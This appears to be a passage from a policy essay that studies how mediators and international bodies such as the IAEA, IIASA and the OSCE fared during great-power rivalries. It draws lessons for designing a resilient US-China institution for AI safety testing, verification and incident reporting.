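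Qatar had refused to mediate while under Iranian fire. In March an Iranian attack had forced it to shut Ras Laffan, the world's largest liquefied natural gas plant. Ahmed, Sewell and colleagues (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the U.S.-Iran deal*, that by mid-May the strikes on Qatar had stopped and the United States and Iran both asked it to help. Qatar could offer more than goodwill because it hosts the largest American base in the region and held at least $20 billion of Iran's frozen money, according to the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National.

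The talks nearly collapsed in June. On the 11th, the United States and Iran were exchanging strikes, and a plane carrying Qatari mediators was stuck on the runway in Tehran. Trump threatened a heavier attack for that night but called it off after Qatar's emir told him a deal was close. Three days later, Israel bombed Beirut, which Iran had called a red line, and the Qataris persuaded Iran not to retaliate.

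Trump's response fits Kydd's 2003 argument, since the advice to hold back came from an ally that Iran had just bombed. Iran's restraint is harder to explain this way, because Iran had little reason to think Qatar was on its side. The frozen money and the prospect of sanctions relief may have mattered more. Ahmed and colleagues relied on unnamed officials, several from Pakistan, one of the mediators, so their account is probably somewhat too favorable to the mediators.

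The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in mid-June. Under it, Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the United States would lift its naval blockade, and the two would have sixty days to negotiate a nuclear agreement. Iran also promised to dilute its highly enriched uranium. It had demanded at least $500 billion in reparations but settled for $300 billion in pledged investment, though it was unclear who would pay.

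The August deadline passed without a final agreement. By 1 December the talks had been stalled for months, according to Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026). Iran was insisting that ships use its designated route through the strait, several vessels had hit mines, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports. Qatar has proposed an interim deal in which the United States would lift the blockade and release some Iranian money, and Iran would let international inspectors into its bombed nuclear sites. Iran would then reopen the strait under an arrangement with Oman that Washington rejects, Xinhua reported on 5 December.

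The mediators are still active. Qatar talks mainly to Iran's civilian leaders, while the United Arab Emirates is in contact with the Revolutionary Guard, the country's most powerful military force. On 3 December Vance met officials from both states at the White House to make sure they were giving Tehran the same message, according to *Scoop*, Ravid's (2026) report for Axios. Sharif visited Tehran the next day and offered to host talks again. But no direct talks are planned, because Iran wants the United States to lift sanctions and end the blockade first, and the Americans refuse to make concessions in exchange for a meeting.

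So interested brokers helped stop the fighting but could not produce a settlement, because the two governments did not want one enough. The channel was also slow. Iran usually took three to seven days to answer a message, The National reported, partly because American and Israeli strikes had killed so many of its leaders. Such a delay would make the channel almost useless for containing an AI accident.

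The diplomacy with Tehran survived because mediation could move from Muscat to Islamabad and Doha when one broker lost favour or came under attack. Switzerland's separate channel to Tehran also stayed open. A testing laboratory in Qatar, unlike the mediation, could not have moved out of missile range.

### Could they mediate on AI?

Several of these states have invested in the American AI industry. The sovereign wealth funds of Qatar and Oman both invested in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2024, and Qatar's fund also invested in Anthropic in 2025. MGX, an Emirati fund, has a stake in OpenAI. Norway's oil fund is a large shareholder in the chipmaker Nvidia. The Gulf states also need American licences to buy advanced chips for their data centres.

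By Kydd's 2003 argument, these interests could help a broker influence Washington. Suppose China plans to cut off exports of critical minerals if an American company starts a particular training run. Qatar would lose money if American companies held back unnecessarily, so the White House could take a Qatari warning seriously. Beijing would have less reason to believe a Qatari warning about American resolve, but it might listen to Pakistan, which relies heavily on China for finance and weapons. Qatar and Pakistan have already worked together on Iran, and would make the kind of small, balanced team that Menninga found effective.

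Interested brokers face two difficulties. A broker has to know something about its friend's opponent that the friend does not, and Qatar probably knows less about Chinese AI laboratories than American intelligence does. Kydd thinks good mediators are rare because the states that know an opponent well tend to sympathise with it. A broker that has invested in an AI company may also be too partisan. It profits when the company grows but suffers only part of the harm if a dangerous model escapes, so it might assure Washington that a real Chinese threat was a bluff.

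These states would be less suited to vouching for compliance. A government that owns part of OpenAI could profit if the company secretly broke a limit on training, so China would be foolish to rely on its word. If the government bought equal stakes in Chinese companies, it would be more even-handed, but it would then have a reason to oppose limits on anyone. Beijing could also expect Washington to put pressure on a mediator that depends on American chips, as it did with the Emirati AI company G42. In 2024 G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment as it secured a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft.

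Qatar, Oman and the Emirates are therefore better suited to carrying proposals and hosting talks than to certifying that each side has kept its promises. A more credible certifier would own little of either country's AI industry and be equally worried about cheating by either.

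## Did neutral seats keep organizations working during the Cold War?

Even before the Cold War, Swiss neutrality had failed to reassure the international organizations in Geneva. The city was home to the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization (ILO), in which governments, employers and trade unions set labour standards. In 1940 German troops occupied most of the surrounding area, and Switzerland seemed in danger of invasion, according to Mayer, in *The ILO during World War II*. The ILO's American director, John Winant, decided to leave. In August 1940 Canada agreed to take forty employees from eighteen countries, and they set up offices at McGill University in Montreal, according to McGill Library's *Interruption*. A small group stayed behind, and the ILO did not move back until 1948, according to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Hansard (1940) records that a British minister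 also told Parliament in August 1940 of plans to move some League staff. The League's economists went to Princeton in the United States.

Winant could not have known that Germany would never invade Switzerland. By moving to Canada, which was at war with Germany, the ILO gave up a neutral location to keep working. The League's neutral seat in Geneva had not kept rivals together in peacetime either. Germany, Japan and Italy all left the League during the 1930s. An AI institution in a small neutral country would need a reserve site and copies of its records abroad, agreed before a crisis.

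### The IAEA in Vienna

In October 1956, a year after Austria declared its neutrality, governments favoured Vienna over Geneva, Copenhagen and Rio de Janeiro as the seat of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency. Fischer, a former IAEA official who wrote a history of the agency, notes that Vienna lay on the frontier between the two blocs and was acceptable to both. Governments also expected the agency to store large amounts of uranium and plutonium, which made a neutral site attractive.

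Moscow valued Austria's neutrality mainly as protection against a revival of West German power, according to Rathkolb (2022). Knoll and Röhrlich (2024), in *Neutral Austria as the Site of International Organizations*, find that neutrality was a main reason the Soviets first suggested Vienna for the IAEA, but that they would also have accepted Geneva. American officials were less enthusiastic about Austria's neutrality, and in 1955 they refused to hold a summit in Vienna because they did not want neutrality to look attractive to other countries.

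They changed their minds for political reasons. The US Department of State's May 1956 memorandum, *Austrian Interest in Selection of Vienna as Permanent Site for IAEA*, reported that Vienna was the clear favourite, with support from the Soviet bloc, India and many Western European countries. If the United States opposed it, the Soviet Union could claim that the West had abandoned Austria. Unlike Switzerland, Austria also belonged to the UN. The Austrians offered buildings, tax exemptions and favourable pension arrangements, and such generous terms could draw an organization away from another neutral state. OPEC, the oil exporters' group, moved from Geneva to Vienna in 1965, partly because Switzerland would not give it the same privileges as other organizations.

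So neutrality helped the superpowers agree on a seat, though it was never the only consideration, and it doesn't explain why both stayed. At first they disagreed about the agency's purpose. The Soviet Union wanted to limit the agency's budget and powers, and for fifteen years Soviet and American delegates fought at every annual conference over which Chinese government should be represented. But the Soviets did not oppose an American as the first director general, according to a 1957 US report published by the National Security Archive.

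In the 1960s the superpowers found a stronger reason to cooperate, because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. Moscow, which particularly feared a West German bomb, dropped its objections to safeguards, the IAEA's checks on nuclear material. Reyes (2024) points out in *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich* that American and Soviet negotiators then presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to other governments. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, gave the agency the job of inspecting countries that had renounced nuclear weapons.

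Most inspections therefore took place in countries such as West Germany, Japan and Canada. The superpowers could support strict inspections without opening their own weapons plants to each other. This is the largest weakness in the comparison with AI, because the most important data centres belong to the rivals themselves. A closer parallel would be an agreement between the rivals to stop other countries from developing the most dangerous models.

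The IAEA's worst crisis with a superpower began in June 1981, when Israel bombed an Iraqi research reactor that was under IAEA safeguards. At the general conference in September 1982, Arab delegations could not find the two-thirds majority they needed to suspend Israel, so they tried to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials, which took only a simple majority. The vote was tied until Madagascar's delegate said he had been present and wanted his vote counted. The conference president allowed it, and the proposal passed by one vote. The American and British delegations walked out, and the United States suspended its participation in the agency while it reviewed its policy.

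The conference had rejected Israel's credentials only for that session, which ended within about an hour of the walkout. Fischer points out the odd result that Israel could then take part in the agency's work as usual, while the United States, the agency's largest contributor, took no part.

American officials spent three months reviewing the alternatives. Their draft report to President Ronald Reagan, in the US Department of State's *Interagency Group Meeting on IAEA Reassessment* (1983), concluded unanimously that IAEA safeguards were critical to American security and that nothing could replace them soon. The director general, Hans Blix, gave the United States a way to return by confirming in writing that Israel remained a full member. Soviet diplomats and the board's Czechoslovak chairman helped persuade the Americans to return in February 1983, two weeks before Reagan called the Soviet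 Union an "evil empire".

The shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was the main factor here. The United States had left over a vote about Israel that it would have found just as offensive in Geneva or New York, and it returned because it needed the inspections. The superpowers were also on the same side of the dispute over whether the agency should keep the United States as a member, so the episode offers little evidence about a break between them.

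The IAEA's seat in Vienna did not make governments report accidents either. According to Reyes, the agency did not know about the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 for three days. At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts gave a frank account of what had gone wrong, and governments soon agreed on a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents. The agency was more useful for learning from the disaster than for warning people about it. An AI incident exchange could easily have the same problem.

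### The institute at Laxenburg

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) is a better test, because relations between the superpowers nearly destroyed it. Its researchers in Laxenburg, outside Vienna, use mathematical models to study problems such as energy supply and air pollution. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) is the most detailed political history of the institute. McDonald worked there and relied mostly on American documents, so his account may favor the institute and its American supporters.

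President Lyndon Johnson approved the idea in 1966 as a way to build bridges to the Soviet bloc. He asked McGeorge Bundy, his former national security adviser and by then head of the Ford Foundation, to explore it. Bundy's Soviet counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, a senior science official and the son-in-law of Premier Aleksei Kosygin. Both governments also wanted practical benefits from the institute. The Americans led the world in modern management methods, and the Soviets wanted to learn them.

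The most difficult question was East Germany, which neither Washington nor Bonn recognised. In June 1968 the Soviets, Poles and East Germans stayed away from a planning meeting in England at the last moment. The negotiators avoided the problem by making the institute non-governmental, with scientific academies and similar bodies as members instead of states. Their governments would provide money and political backing. This also kept the Soviet foreign ministry largely out of the project, which gave Gvishiani more freedom. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia that August had no visible effect on the talks.

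The Americans preferred London or Paris to Vienna, and American academics who answered a questionnaire ranked Vienna very low as a place to work. In 1969 Bundy and Gvishiani agreed orally on a seat in Britain, with an American director and a Soviet council chairman. The Soviets later pressed for Vienna because it was close, neutral and cheap, and had few strikes. By late 1971 the only rival was Fontainebleau, near Paris, where estimates of the renovation costs kept rising. To match Austria's tax privileges, France would have needed a formal treaty between governments, which the United States and West Germany would not sign alongside East Germany. Laxenburg, near Vienna, won in a divided vote in September 1972, and twelve organizations founded the institute the next month.

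The superpowers were each to pay a third of the budget. The director was American and the council chairman Soviet. The voting rules let either bloc stop a decision, though the council nearly always worked by consensus. English was the only official language, at Gvishiani's insistence. The first director, Howard Raiffa, a Harvard mathematician, needed his Soviet deputy to countersign every cheque. The deputy was often in Moscow, so Raiffa paid for urgent needs from a Ford Foundation grant and asked the council to replenish the grant. At first he could hire Soviet scientists only from lists that Moscow supplied, a practice that ended within three years, but he could reject a whole list and wait for a longer one.

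#### Spies and open files

Both governments worried about spies, and the Soviet bloc worried about defections too. Several Eastern scientists asked Raiffa about defecting. He discouraged them, because a defection would probably have ended the institute.

Raiffa dealt with espionage by making sure IIASA had nothing worth stealing. The institute did no secret research and avoided military subjects. Raiffa kept no confidential files, never locked his office and tolerated colleagues who probably worked for intelligence services, to the dismay of American officials. McDonald thinks those from the East mostly watched their own countrymen. The policy did not prevent a scandal in 1981, when a British magazine accused Arkady Belozerov, the institute's Soviet secretary, of spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it but resigned at once and went home.

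An institute that publishes AI safety research could adopt most of Raiffa's rules, but a laboratory that holds model weights or unreleased test results could not. IIASA's council was so cautious that in 1974 it rejected even a summer exercise on the economics of deep-sea mining, because governments were negotiating the law of the sea.

#### How IIASA lost Washington and kept the Americans

In its first budget, the Reagan administration cut funding for IIASA, citing other priorities, weak research and a lack of Soviet reciprocity. Several hundred American scientists protested, and Congress restored the money for 1982. The administration then cut it again and added national security to its reasons. Congress rejected the other arguments but left the security judgement to the president. In March 1982 Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, confirmed the decision in a letter that also cited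 Soviet abuse of the institute and the repression in Poland. The National Academy of Sciences, IIASA's American member, announced that it would leave at the end of the year.

American membership could continue because the United States had not joined as a state. Former directors and other supporters looked for a new American member, and the administration promised neither to help nor to hinder them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society in Massachusetts, took over the membership on 1 January 1983. It raised $1.15 million for that year, 57 per cent of what it owed, while the Soviet member paid $1.92 million.

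The Soviets nearly left as well. Kosygin had died in 1980, and many Soviet officials saw no reason to pay for an institute that the American government had abandoned. According to McDonald, high-level officials had already decided to withdraw when Gvishiani organised a lobbying campaign. It reached Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB and soon to be the Soviet leader, who agreed that the Soviets should stay. His support probably did not reassure the American officials who thought that the institute served Soviet intelligence.

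Britain's Royal Society withdrew, citing the American decision, and the group that hoped to replace it could not raise the money. Washington allowed grants for individual projects after 1984, but security reviews made each application take more than a year. In 1987 the council lowered the required contributions to match what the Americans were paying. In 1989 the American Academy threatened to leave unless full government support returned. Officials found no remaining security objection, and President George H. W. Bush agreed that December, a month after the Berlin Wall fell.

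IIASA proved resilient as a research body, keeping Americans and Soviets working together through the worst years of the 1980s. James Vaupel, an American demographer, and Anatoli Yashin, a Russian mathematician, met at the institute in 1981 and wrote at least thirteen papers together there. But McDonald found little evidence that the understanding scientists gained there systematically influenced government policy.

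The form of membership did the most to save the institute, because it let one American organization replace another without a treaty or a vote in Congress. McDonald also credits the number of members, since an institute with only two would probably have collapsed. Personal loyalty mattered too, although a charter can't guarantee it. Raiffa and Gvishiani had spent years on the project and knew whom to call.

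The Austrian location probably helped more than the founders' reasons for choosing it suggest. Britain expelled or barred 105 Soviet officials as suspected spies in September 1971. An institute in London with a Soviet chairman could have lost staff in a similar expulsion, and after 1982 its host country would have had no member in the institute. Austria remained a member throughout and had no similar quarrel with either superpower. However, France remained a member until 1993, so a site near Paris might also have survived.

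Computers caused difficulties from the beginning. In 1970 the Soviets hinted that they might join only if IIASA were exempt from the American embargo on computer sales to the Soviet Union. The Americans ignored the hint and the Soviets dropped it. During the 1980s IIASA changed its international computer connections to meet American concerns, and in 1989 two security experts from AT&T inspected the site. American export rules applied to IIASA's equipment even in a neutral country, and such rules would matter far more to a body whose main instrument is an AI chip.

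#### IIASA since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, IIASA spoke out against the war but warned that cutting scientific ties would close an unofficial channel to Russia. Its article *Pleas for peace* publicised a letter in *Nature* which argued that Western institutions were wrong to suspend all collaboration. Ukraine, a member since 1994, has continued joint projects with IIASA during the war. China increased its contribution from 2026, according to IIASA (2026). These are signs of a healthy institute, but to test its resilience we would need to know whether Russian scientists still take part in its work on the same terms as before.

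The American member is now the National Science Foundation, a government agency, according to IIASA's page on the United States. This provides steadier money than private fundraising did in the 1980s, but it also gives a president direct power over the membership again. An AI body that copied IIASA should therefore have a private organization ready to take over the membership.

### Two negotiations in one city

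American and Soviet officials held two kinds of arms talks in Geneva at the same time, and only one survived the crisis of 1983. Since both were held in the same city, something other than location must explain the difference.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972 to oversee compliance with the agreements they had signed that year on missile defences and long-range missiles. Each government sent a commissioner and a team of experts to Geneva at least twice a year. The commission had no neutral chairman or inspectors, and neither government could publish the proceedings without the other's consent.

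It settled several disputes in the 1970s. The Americans complained that the Soviets were using an air-defence radar during missile tests in a way that might break the treaty, and the activity soon stopped. The Soviets complained about shelters over American missile silos, which blocked their satellites' view, and the Americans altered them. In 1976, before the Americans had raised the matter, Soviet officials admitted that they were late in dismantling 41 old launchers. Secrecy made such admissions easier, because neither government had to give way in public.

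The commission did much worse with a large, deliberate violation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, at a site where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet representatives insisted that it was for tracking objects in space, and Moscow did not admit the violation until 1989. Reagan's officials came to believe that complaints brought to the commission went unresolved.

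The other Geneva talks were about new limits on medium-range nuclear missiles in Europe. On 23 November 1983, as the first new American missiles arrived in West Germany, the Soviet delegation walked out. In December the Soviets also refused to set a date for resuming the Geneva talks on long-range missiles or the Vienna talks on conventional forces. The Vienna talks restarted in March 1984, but the Geneva missile negotiations did not resume until March 1985, in a new form.

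The commission kept meeting during the break. In June 1985 it clarified when the two governments should consult about a nuclear incident involving terrorists or another unknown group. An AI incident channel would need to settle a similar question.

Shared interest explains the difference better than anything about Geneva. Both sides still wanted the 1972 limits on missile defences, and they had little to lose by discussing compliance in private. The missile talks were part of a public struggle over Western European opinion, and walking out of them was a way to protest against the new missiles. For the United States and China, this suggests keeping a technical compliance group separate from any negotiation that either leader might want to leave publicly.

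### Walkouts in Geneva, and a body that stayed in New York

A seat in neutral Geneva did not stop the Soviet Union from leaving the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 1949, less than a year after the organization's first assembly. The Soviets complained that the WHO was expensive and did too little for countries ruined by the war. Most of their allies followed. The WHO's constitution had no procedure for withdrawal, so its officials refused to accept the withdrawals and listed the absent countries as inactive members.

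That legal fiction later made it easier for the Soviet Union to return. It did so in 1957, after Stalin's death, without having to apply again, and the WHO asked for only a token share of the missed contributions. A year later a Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox, which succeeded with Soviet vaccine and an American director. But the WHO had failed the test of resilience for about eight years, because the legal fiction did not prevent the absence and the absent members came back only when Soviet policy changed.

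The United States left the ILO in November 1977, after giving the two years' notice required by its constitution. The American complaints were partly about the Cold War. Employers and unions vote separately from governments in the ILO, and the United States argued that Soviet employers and unions were not independent of their government. It also accused the organization of excusing Soviet violations of labour standards and of taking up political disputes, such as the one over Palestine, that had little to do with labour. The ILO lost a quarter of its budget and had to cut staff.

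The United States returned in February 1980, when President Jimmy Carter judged that the ILO had improved. The Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan and relations with Moscow were at their worst in years, so a thaw cannot explain the return. The long notice period gave the other members time to plan and to learn what would bring Washington back. Geneva's neutrality had no visible effect on the American withdrawal or return.

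The Soviet Union never left the UN, although the headquarters were in the United States, its rival. It did boycott the Security Council from January 1950 because the Nationalist government in Taiwan still held China's seat. In June, North Korea invaded the South, and the Council backed a military response that the Soviets could have vetoed. The Soviet delegate had returned by August.

The Soviets still disliked having the UN headquarters in New York. Around 1960 they suggested moving it to Vienna, according to Kofler, a historian of the 1961 summit there. In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, New York and New Jersey refused to let Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko's plane land at their civilian airports. The US government offered a military airfield instead, but he cancelled his trip to the General Assembly. An American diplomat told the UN that members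 who felt unwelcome were free to leave, and that he would wave them goodbye from the dock.

Gromyko's absence shows a drawback of meeting in a rival's country, and a neutral host would probably have let him land. But the Soviet Union kept its mission in New York and its seat on the Security Council because it valued the veto more than easy access to meetings.

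## Why did the OSCE stall after 2022 despite its seat in neutral Vienna?

Russia has stayed in the OSCE and used its power to block decisions, much as the Soviet Union did in the Security Council. The OSCE grew out of a conference that ended in Helsinki in 1975, where the Cold War blocs agreed on principles such as respect for borders and human rights. In *How creative diplomacy has averted a collapse of the OSCE*, the journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein (2023) judged that the war in Ukraine had hurt the OSCE more than any other international institution.

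The OSCE was already in Vienna when it worked better, so its location can't explain the stall. It stalled because more members had quarrels they were willing to pursue through its voting rule, which had not changed.

### How one objection stops a decision

The OSCE has about 2,000 staff. It has a small secretariat in Vienna and field missions in the Balkans, Moldova and Central Asia. Its human rights office, ODIHR, is based in Warsaw and observes elections. Each year a different country holds the chair. That country's foreign minister leads the organization, and its ambassador runs the weekly meetings of the Permanent Council, where the members' envoys make most decisions.

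The OSCE's rules define consensus as "the absence of any objection", according to its own account of its decision-making. A government that dislikes a text can therefore let it pass by keeping quiet. But a single objection from any of the 57 members blocks a decision, and the chair cannot call a majority vote instead.

What an objection does depends on what happens when there is no decision:

- **A budget.** The secretariat proposes a figure, the delegations bargain over it, and the chair puts the result to the Permanent Council. If anyone objects, the secretariat may spend only one twelfth of the last agreed budget each month. With the 2021 budget of 138.2 million euros, that came to about 11.5 million a month.
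- **A mission.** Most mandates last for a fixed period, often a year. If one state objects to an extension, the mission has to close.
- **A chair.** The foreign ministers normally choose the chair well in advance. The rules provide no substitute if they fail to agree.

An objection is therefore an irritation in the first case, fatal in the second and possibly crippling in the third. The founders of an AI inspection body could keep the consensus rule and still avoid the worst of these effects by giving inspectors a mandate that lasts until the members agree to end it.

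Russia defends the consensus rule, and so do small states outside any alliance. *A Contested Consensus Rule* explains that these states rely on it for influence they would not otherwise have. Any change to the rule would itself need consensus, and Switzerland concluded that changing it was unrealistic after looking into the idea as OSCE chair in 2014.

The OSCE's consensus rule has a few exceptions. Under one adopted in 1992, the other members can act without the consent of a state that grossly violates its commitments, and they used it that year to suspend Yugoslavia. But all the others must agree, and Belarus would presumably protect Russia. In a body that included the United States and China, either could block the use of such a clause against it with the support of just one other member.

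### Vetoes before and after the invasion

In the summer of 2020, Azerbaijan, Tajikistan and Turkey opposed new terms for the heads of ODIHR and the media freedom office, who had criticised them. Other governments then refused to extend the terms of only the other two senior officials. All four of the OSCE's top posts were empty until December.

Armenia held up the extension of the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine in early 2021. Diplomats saw this partly as a protest at how the OSCE had handled Armenia's war with Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh the year before, according to commonspace.eu's *Armenia accused of brinkmanship over extension of OSCE Special Monitoring Mission*. Members did not agree on the 2021 budget until August. Friesendorf, a researcher at a Hamburg peace institute, recounts that Russia also refused to extend a smaller mission that watched two checkpoints on its border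 with Ukraine, then massed troops near the border.

The OSCE had run a large monitoring mission in Ukraine since 2014, with unarmed civilians who recorded ceasefire violations in the east. On 31 March 2022, five weeks after the full-scale invasion, Russia blocked the mission's extension. The invasion had already largely stopped the mission's work, and the OSCE had evacuated most of the international monitors. The veto ended the mission and meant that the monitors could not return without Moscow's consent.

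The OSCE mission's Ukrainian employees were in more danger. In April 2022 Russian-controlled forces in eastern Ukraine detained several of them. Courts in the occupied territories later sentenced Maksym Petrov and Dmytro Shabanov to thirteen years for treason and Vadym Golda to fourteen for espionage. All three were still in custody in December 2026, when Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, again called for their release, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua. The mission's agreement on immunities was with Ukraine, and the occupying authorities ignored it. Staff of an AI institution who inspected sites outside the host country would run a similar risk, especially if they were citizens of one of the rival states.

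Estonia had offered to chair the OSCE in 2024, but Russia objected. The dispute lasted until the ministers met in Skopje at the end of November 2023 and accepted Malta instead, a month before the chairmanship began. They also extended the terms of the four senior officials, but only by nine months. The posts fell vacant again in September 2024, and in December the members filled them as a package, with candidates from Turkey, Greece, the Netherlands and Norway. Feridun Sinirlioğlu, a Turkish diplomat, became secretary general.

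Packages like this work because each government gets something it would lose by objecting. They also take a long time to assemble and favour candidates nobody strongly dislikes.

| Year | Chair | Budget for the year | Other decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Sweden, then outside NATO | Agreed in August | Russia ended the border mission |
| 2022 | Poland, in NATO | None | Russia ended the monitoring mission in Ukraine |
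| 2023 | North Macedonia, in NATO | None | Malta replaced Estonia as the next chair |
| 2024 | Malta, neutral | None | Members filled the four senior posts |
| 2025 | Finland, in NATO | None | No agreement on a chair for 2027 |
| 2026 | Switzerland, neutral | Agreed in March | Members agreed the 2027 budget early, but no chair by 5 December |

### How the OSCE kept working

Monthly funding paid the OSCE's salaries, but according to Friesendorf and Kartsonaki, it made strategic planning impossible in 2022, and inflation and bad exchange rates left the organization short of money. It is hard to sign a long lease or recruit a specialist when managers know only the next month's budget.

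OSCE members could evidently still make small bargains sometimes, even though they could not agree on a whole budget. At the *1485th Special Plenary Meeting of the Permanent Council*, they adopted a decision on surplus cash and extra provisional spending for ODIHR in 2024. Armenia, Azerbaijan, Canada, Britain and others attached their own interpretations to the text.

Voluntary contributions gave the secretariat more freedom. Governments can pay for particular projects, or lend staff and premises, outside the core budget. This became important in Ukraine after June 2022, when Russia forced the closure of a second OSCE office there, which ran reform projects. That November the secretariat started a Support Programme for Ukraine, funded by donor governments, for work such as clearing mines and helping victims of the war. The programme needs Ukraine's cooperation and the donors' money, but Russia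 cannot end it by objecting to a mandate or a budget line.

The drawback of voluntary funding is that donors choose what to support. *Consensus or Collapse?* (Kantaria, 2026), an October policy brief for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, recommends more voluntary funding but warns against letting donors' preferences restrict it. Donor money could keep an AI testing body's laboratory open during a deadlock, but if all of it came from America's allies, China would have good reason to stop regarding the results as impartial.

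#### The Moscow Mechanism

The OSCE can also investigate human rights problems without consensus, through the Moscow Mechanism, which its members created in 1991. If one state believes that another poses a particularly serious threat to human rights commitments, it can start an inquiry with the support of at least nine others. The requesting states choose one expert from a standing list. The accused state may choose a second, and those two choose a third. If the accused state refuses to take part, the first expert can work alone.

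In March 2022, 45 states used a cooperative version of the procedure with Ukraine, which invited the experts. Their report, published in April, found clear patterns of violations of the laws of war by Russian forces. In July, 38 states used the procedure against Russia over repression at home. Russia did not cooperate, so Angelika Nussberger, a German law professor, wrote that report alone. Another inquiry, on Georgia, produced sharp criticism in the spring of 2026, as *Georgia's gain, the OSCE's shame?* (Canbäck, 2026) describes.

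A minority of members can therefore get facts on the record despite a veto. But the reports are not binding, and the experts cannot enter a country without its consent. Nussberger could draw on published laws and the testimony of Russian activists. An expert investigating a secret training run would find much less evidence outside the data centre. The model is better suited to AI accidents with visible effects than to limits on training.

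Field missions outside Ukraine also continued. Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, found that the war had "shaped but not derailed" the OSCE's work in many places, from Moldova to Central Asia. The OSCE's record on resilience is mixed. It kept Russia, Ukraine and the United States as members and went on observing elections, but it lost its largest mission when the conflict it was monitoring became a full-scale war.

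### Why the members agreed on a budget in 2026

On 19 March 2026 the Permanent Council adopted a budget of 123,081,500 euros, after the OSCE had gone four years and eleven weeks without one. This was 15.1 million euros, or 10.9 per cent, less than the 2021 budget, as Stephanie Liechtenstein (2026) reported in *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock*. More than a hundred employees would have to leave, according to the OSCE (2026).

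The cut almost exactly matched a demand made by the American representative, Brendan Hanrahan, at the ministers' meeting in Vienna in December 2025. He had called for a reduction of at least 15 million euros within a year and made continued American participation conditional on cuts and reform. For the first time since 2022, the United States did not join in condemning the invasion, according to Liechtenstein (2025) in *Ministerial Council lays bare the OSCE’s mounting challenges and struggle for relevance*.

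Russia had blocked earlier budgets mainly because of ODIHR's activities, so a smaller organization suited it too. Its ambassador to the OSCE, Dmitry Polyansky, later said that American opposition to any budget increase matched Moscow's priorities, while European governments kept asking for more money. Sputnik, the Russian state agency, reported his remarks in November. The Europeans presumably preferred a reduced OSCE to one without the United States.

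By then, Armenia and Azerbaijan also no longer had a reason to fight over their conflict at the OSCE. Both had vetoed budgets because of the organization's role in it, but in August 2025 they signed a peace deal in Washington, and the OSCE closed the negotiating structures it had maintained for them since 1992.

On 27 November 2026 the members agreed on a 2027 budget of 123.2 million euros, an increase of 0.1 per cent. According to *Бюджет ОБСЕ на 2027 год принят консенсусом, сообщил Полянский* (2026), a Russian financial news report from ПРАЙМ, Polyansky said Russia had joined the consensus because the drafters had listened to its comments, and he welcomed the fact that spending on the human rights institutions would stay at the 2026 level. Alexandre Fasel, the Swiss state secretary for foreign affairs, pointed out that the members had not approved a budget so early in twenty years.

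The OSCE did recover while Russia and Ukraine were still at war. But the recovery followed a thaw between Washington and Moscow, so it is weaker evidence that an institution can recover during a break between great powers. The members also didn't change the rule that caused the deadlock, and Kantaria points out that it could happen again.

### The missing chair

The foreign ministers' annual meeting, held in Lugano, Switzerland, on 3 and 4 December 2026, ended without a chair for 2027. The original candidates were Cyprus and Georgia. According to Canbäck, Turkey was blocking Cyprus over their dispute about the island's north, and several European Union countries were blocking Georgia because of its retreat from democracy. Russia was not the main obstacle this time. Polyansky said in November that Russia had no clear position on Georgia because the Georgians had not explained what they planned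 to do.

In mid-November the Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, proposed agreeing on the chairs for 2027, 2028 and 2029 together. Armenia, Azerbaijan, Austria and Norway offered to serve, according to La Télé. Corriere del Ticino's *L'OSCE saluta Lugano senza presidenza, «in gioco c'è tutto»* (2026) counts six willing countries, presumably including Cyprus and Georgia. The Swiss government said that a large majority supported its plan, but the OSCE decides by consensus.

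Fasel warned in his closing speech that without a chair there would be no Permanent Council, no committee meetings, no decisions and no special representatives, according to Noovo Info's *L'OSCE clôt sa conférence annuelle sans accord sur sa future présidence* (2026). He was trying to frighten the members into a compromise, and his prediction is untested. Members could perhaps improvise a temporary chair, but they would have to agree on that too. With a budget in place, the OSCE could begin 2027 able to pay its staff but with no one to chair its meetings.

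According to *OSCE summit fails to replace Switzerland as chair country* (Ziegler, 2026), the members had until 31 December to decide, and the Swiss planned more consultations in Vienna the week after Lugano. The foreign ministers of the United States, Russia, Britain and France had all stayed away from Lugano. The members reached some smaller agreements, including one on anticipating the security effects of new technologies, according to *Il nodo sulla presidenza mette a rischio il futuro dell'organizzazione* (Ticinonews, 2026).

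An AI institution could easily avoid this problem with a charter that assigns the chair in alphabetical order or keeps the outgoing chair in office until the members agree on a successor.

### What the Swiss chair and the Vienna seat contributed

Switzerland deserves some credit for the two budgets, because its diplomats ran the consultations and could talk to every side. According to Мамров (2026), in *Полянский заявил, что постоянный совет ОБСЕ принял бюджет в 123,2 млн евро*, Polyansky said that the Swiss had kept up a normal diplomatic dialogue with Russia, although on matters of principle they mostly took positions close to the European Union's. Russia was apparently willing to work with a chair whose views it did not consider neutral.

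The effect of the chair's neutrality is hard to judge. Malta, which is neutral, failed to get a budget agreed in 2024, while North Macedonia, a NATO member, brokered the compromise over Estonia. Finland, also in NATO, failed to get a budget agreed in 2025, but it was negotiating before the United States had won its cuts, so a Finnish chair might well have succeeded in March 2026.

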